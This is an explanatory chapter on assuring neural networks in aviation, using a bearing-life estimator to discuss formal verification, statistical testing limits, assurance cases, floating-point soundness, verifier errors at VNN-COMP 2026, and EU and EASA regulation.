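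An error in such a formula can be dangerous. One of their examples is the rule "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward". If a model leaves out the second condition, the formula forbids the car from waiting at a green light while someone is crossing, and a verifier would confirm that the system complies.

There has been no comparable advance for world models. Britain's research agency ARIA has funded a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach, but no checker can verify a world model as Lean verifies a proof. Where full certification is infeasible, Marra and colleagues suggest probability bounds, certificates for individual components, or guarantees that apply only under specified operating conditions. They regard the question of when guarantees for components extend to the whole system as an open research problem.

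## An aircraft maintenance network: the evidence regulators ask for

Before approving an aircraft, a regulator has to judge whether the evidence about its components shows that the whole aircraft is safe. In 2023, the European aviation regulator EASA and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, published ForMuLA, a joint study of what formal methods could add to the evidence when a component is a neural network. Formal methods, such as the verifiers used on ACAS Xu, are mathematical techniques for proving properties of software and hardware. The test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last.

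Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate to decide when to replace the bearing. If the estimate is too low, they throw away a good bearing, and if it is too high, they may leave a worn one in the aircraft. They can still inspect the bearing, so a wrong estimate is less dangerous than a wrong turn in a near collision. Ladner and colleagues mention that pilots could also use such networks to check the condition of components during flight.

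### Three properties of a bearing estimator

The network takes a window of sensor measurements from successive moments and outputs one number, the remaining life. Collins submitted three versions of the network to VNN-COMP, along with three types of property. The versions differ in size, but all are convolutional networks with ReLU neurons.

The first type is robustness, which means that errors in a few measurements change the estimate only slightly. For a network f and a recording x, we can write it as

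if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for a few chosen measurements, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all others,
then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ the permitted error

The benchmark alters between 2 and 16 measurements by 5% to 40%.

The second type, monotonicity, requires that stronger signs of wear never raise the estimate. The benchmark shifts the measurements in a given recording x by 5% to 20%, and the natural requirement is that f(x′) ≤ f(x) for every shifted recording x′ that shows more wear than x. Since x is fixed, f(x) is a known number, and the verifier only has to find an upper limit for f(x′).

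This local version is weaker than full monotonicity. Suppose the estimate is 100 hours for the original recording, 90 hours after a shift of 10% and 95 hours after a shift of 20%. The property holds because both shifted estimates are below 100, even though the estimate rises from 90 to 95 hours as the wear gets worse. To rule this out, a verifier has to compare every pair of recordings, which means reasoning about two runs of the network at once. The competition's old specification format could not express such comparisons, but the version introduced in 2026 can.

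Properties of the third type have an "if-then" form like those for ACAS Xu. If the measurements lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range. Wider input ranges make the property more useful but usually harder to prove.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, studied an estimator of this kind. They replaced properties covering all inputs with local properties covering inputs near the recordings in a test set, and combined bounds on the output with a search for counterexamples by simulation. They reported that the method is practical but left open how well the local proofs substitute for proofs of the original properties. The gap could be large, because a proof that lets 16 measurements vary keeps the rest of the window fixed, and a new recording will almost certainly differ in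 those other measurements too.

EASA concludes that formal methods can provide evidence about a network's robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks. The study used statistical methods to check the quality of the data. Formal methods could not have replaced these, because a proof about the network can't show whether the training recordings resemble those from bearings in service. A verifier also can't prove that an estimate of 100 hours is accurate, because that requires running real bearings until they wear out.

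### Limits of testing and of proof

For failures that could destroy an aircraft, the usual target is less than one per billion flight hours. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that λ is below one in a billion, we need a T so long that a worse system would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through it. This gives

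T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to fly 3 billion hours. If the system failed once during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. After retraining the network, engineers would have to start the count again.

Simulation is faster but doesn't solve the problem. At one decision per second, 3 billion hours contain about 10¹³ decisions, which a computer that runs a small network a million times per second could finish in about four months. But the result would apply to real flights only if rare faults and weather conditions were as common in the simulation as in reality, and nobody knows those frequencies to one part in a billion.

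Conventional software has the same problem. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a textbook chapter on safety-related systems, explains that this is why safety requirements for software mostly concern the development process, even though people care about the finished software. In aviation, engineers have to show that every part of the code traces back to a requirement and that their tests exercise all of it, because untested code may do something nobody asked for.

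Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins, explains why neither check works for a network. No weight corresponds to a particular requirement. Full test coverage is also too easy to reach, because the program does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can execute almost all of the code. Yet training can introduce unintended behaviour. Researchers used a verifier to examine a collision avoidance network from Boeing and found that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but did not always turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

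Proof is also limited, because no verifier can decide for every possible program whether it will ever do something unsafe. If such a verifier existed, we could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code. The program would do something unsafe if the verifier returned "safe" and stop if it returned "unsafe", so the verifier would be wrong either way. In 1936, Alan Turing used a similar argument to show that no program can decide for all programs whether they will eventually stop.

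The bearing network does a fixed number of calculations and then stops, so this limit doesn't affect it, and a complete verifier can decide its properties given enough time. The limit applies to networks that run in a loop with unlimited memory, since these can imitate any program. Engineers can still prove that a particular network of this kind is safe, especially if they designed it with a proof in mind, but any sound verifier will fail to reach an answer for some of them.

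### From operating conditions to monitoring

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down from requirements to code on one side and back up through tests on the other. For learned components, EASA uses a W, where the additional strokes stand for preparing the data and training the network. Applied to the bearing network, the main steps are:

1. Define the operating conditions, such as the loads, speeds, temperatures and sensors for which the estimates have to be valid.
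2. Collect recordings that cover these conditions, and keep some of them out of training.
3. Train the network to a target accuracy set in advance, and check how it behaves on new recordings and on slightly altered ones.
4. Turn the trained model into a program for the computer that will run it, and show that the program keeps the model's properties.
5. Provide explanations. Engineers and investigators need to find out why an estimate was wrong, and maintenance staff need to know when to doubt one.
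6. Monitor the network in service, so that staff learn when the measurements fall outside the conditions from the first step.

The second step is hard because there can be so many combinations of operating conditions. If ten conditions each have five levels, there are almost ten million combinations, and no airline has recordings for all of them. The engineers have to argue that the missing combinations either don't matter or resemble the ones they have. Data that represent the operating conditions were one of the three main topics of MLEAP, a research project that EASA launched in 2022, along with robustness and guarantees about performance on new data.

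Aviation documents and research papers can use "robustness" differently. Cofer uses the word for a property that concerns inputs near the edge of the operating conditions. His term "stability" is close to the local robustness that researchers prove for image classifiers.

Regulators ask for more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. Cofer suggests starting with networks whose failure would be minor and with simple networks that have a few numerical inputs of known range. For the first kind, engineers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements, perhaps with some additional information about its data and design. The second kind could serve even the most critical functions, because engineers can prove its properties or test it on very closely spaced inputs. They can also round each input to one of a fixed set of values and test every combination.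 With five inputs and 50 values each, a computer can test all 312.5 million combinations. Rounding makes the network less precise, but it leaves no inputs untested.

Neither route works for a network that reads camera images and controls a landing. For such cases, Collins has worked on run-time assurance, which is similar to a shield. In a demonstration with two aircraft, a network planned how to avoid the other aircraft, and a monitor could switch to a conventional backup planner. The engineers also tried an intentionally defective network. With run-time assurance, the safety argument depends mainly on the monitor and the backup planner, which engineers can develop by conventional methods.

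### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. It starts from a main claim, for example that planning maintenance with the network's estimates does not make bearing failures in flight more likely. The engineers divide this into narrower claims until each one is specific enough for evidence to support it. For the bearing network, part of an assurance case might look like this, with invented numbers:

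| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The test recordings resemble those from bearings in service | Comparison with the fleet's loads, speeds and temperatures | A new type of sensor |
| Estimates are rarely more than 50 hours too high | Tests on bearings that played no part in training | Too few worn-out bearings in the test |
| Errors in a few measurements change an estimate by at most 20 hours | Proofs around the test recordings | A fault that affects all measurements |
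| The program gives the same estimates as the trained model | Comparison of outputs and a limit on rounding errors | A software update |
| Staff find out when an estimate is unreliable | Tests of the monitor and trials with staff | Frequent false alarms that staff learn to ignore |

Tests are good evidence for a modest claim. If the estimates for 59 randomly chosen bearings are all acceptable, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of estimates are unacceptable. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, part of its guidance on assuring machine learning, accepts evidence from tests or from analysis of the model, and requires test data to be separate from training data. For the bearing network, the test data should come from different bearings, since two recordings of the same bearing may be almost identical.

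Only the third claim in the table rests on a proof, and that proof can't make up for weak evidence about the recordings. The argument also needs a reason why the five claims together are enough. NASA (2024) lists the kinds of evidence that are relevant and necessary for learned components in aircraft, but this list doesn't settle whether a particular argument is convincing.

The manufacturer usually writes the assurance case, so it may look mainly for evidence that supports what it already believes. This happened with a conventional aircraft, the British Nimrod patrol plane. One caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and an official review found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Independent reviewers can reduce this risk by searching for evidence against each claim, as in the last column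 of the table.

### From the trained model to the running program

The fourth claim in the table needs separate evidence because most verifiers assume exact numbers, whereas computers round. In the common double-precision format, 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation, and the computer can round it to 2⁵³. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

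A network adds up thousands of terms, and a graphics processor splits such a sum into parts that it adds in parallel. The order of addition can differ between devices, and sometimes between runs on the same device. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a valid proof for the exact network need not hold for the deployed one, and they found this weakness in every verifier they tested.

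Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a property with a margin. For a sum of n terms in any order, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding step. In single precision, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If 1,000 terms have absolute values that add up to 100, the error is therefore at most about 0.006. A proof that the exact sum stays 0.01 below its limit then also holds for the rounded sum. The method fails if huge terms cancel. In the example with 2⁵³, the formula gives a possible error of 4 for a correct result of 1. Errors from one layer also enter the next, so the limit for a deep network may become too loose to be useful.

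Another remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention as a way to make verification hold in practice. The computer stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total doesn't exceed the largest number the computer can store. Many quantised networks work this way, with eight-bit weights. A 32-bit total can hold the sum of more than 130,000 products of 8-bit numbers, so engineers can often rule out overflow with one multiplication. With fixed-point arithmetic, rounding happens only at known points and by a known maximum amount.

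But quantising a network changes its weights, so a proof about the original network doesn't apply to the quantised one. The engineers have to verify the quantised network and test its accuracy again.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is also a program and can contain errors. At VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample:

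| Tool | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's developer describes it as an early work in progress, so its 955 failures are weak evidence about established tools. NeuralSAT's 94 are more worrying, because the tool finished fourth. The count combines two kinds of failure. Engineers waste time looking for a fault that isn't there if a tool wrongly reports a violation, but they may approve an unsafe network if it wrongly reports a proof. The organisers don't know the right answer to most instances in advance and usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so the real number of false proofs could be higher.

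Ladner and colleagues checked counterexamples more strictly in 2026. In earlier years, a counterexample could miss the specification by a small tolerance. If the property was y ≤ 2.5 and the network's true maximum was 2.49995, one tool could correctly prove the property while another submitted the input that gives 2.49995 as a violation, and the organisers might have accepted both answers. Now the input has to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to declare another tool's proof wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding also affects the outputs they compute.

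Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claimed proof is harder to check. One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much smaller program can check it, as Lean's kernel does in mathematics. Take the two-neuron network from the section on aircraft, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs between −1 and 1 and the property y ≤ 2.5. For the branch where the first neuron is inactive, the proof could consist of three inequalities, each with a multiplier:

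| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 1 | ½ |
| −x₂ ≤ 1 | ½ |

The checker multiplies, adds and gets y ≤ 2, which proves the property for this branch. It only has to confirm that each inequality is valid, that the sum is right and that the branches together cover every case. How the verifier chose the neuron or found the multipliers doesn't matter. A verifier that splits a problem into a million branches may have to write down a million calculations, so proofs can become very long. The competition's organisers regard mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

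### What European law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a law from 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Three of its articles cover much the same ground as the expert group's earlier guidelines on transparency, human control and robustness:

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations that use a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and its known limitations.
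- Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on a machine too much.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including measures against adversarial examples where they are relevant.

These articles are much less specific than the properties Collins wrote for its network. Article 15 doesn't require a proof or specify how large a change a system must withstand. Article 13 doesn't require explanations to be faithful.

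The articles apply to aviation only indirectly. Article 108 requires lawmakers to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules for AI systems that serve as safety components. Whether the bearing network would count as one depends on how the airline uses it. Safety depends on the network if staff skip inspections because its estimate is high, but not if they inspect every bearing anyway and use the estimate only to plan their work.

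EASA published its first proposal for such rules in November 2025. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that it covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and that the public had three months to comment. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that will add this general framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation.

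The industry's technical standard for learned components, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was also unfinished when *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026) discussed it. The American regulator, the FAA, is taking a different approach by learning from individual applications before it writes broader standards. This can get simple systems into service sooner, but early applicants can't know exactly what evidence they will need.

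The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 13 to 15 will not directly bind an aircraft manufacturer on either date, because those requirements apply to aviation through its own rules.
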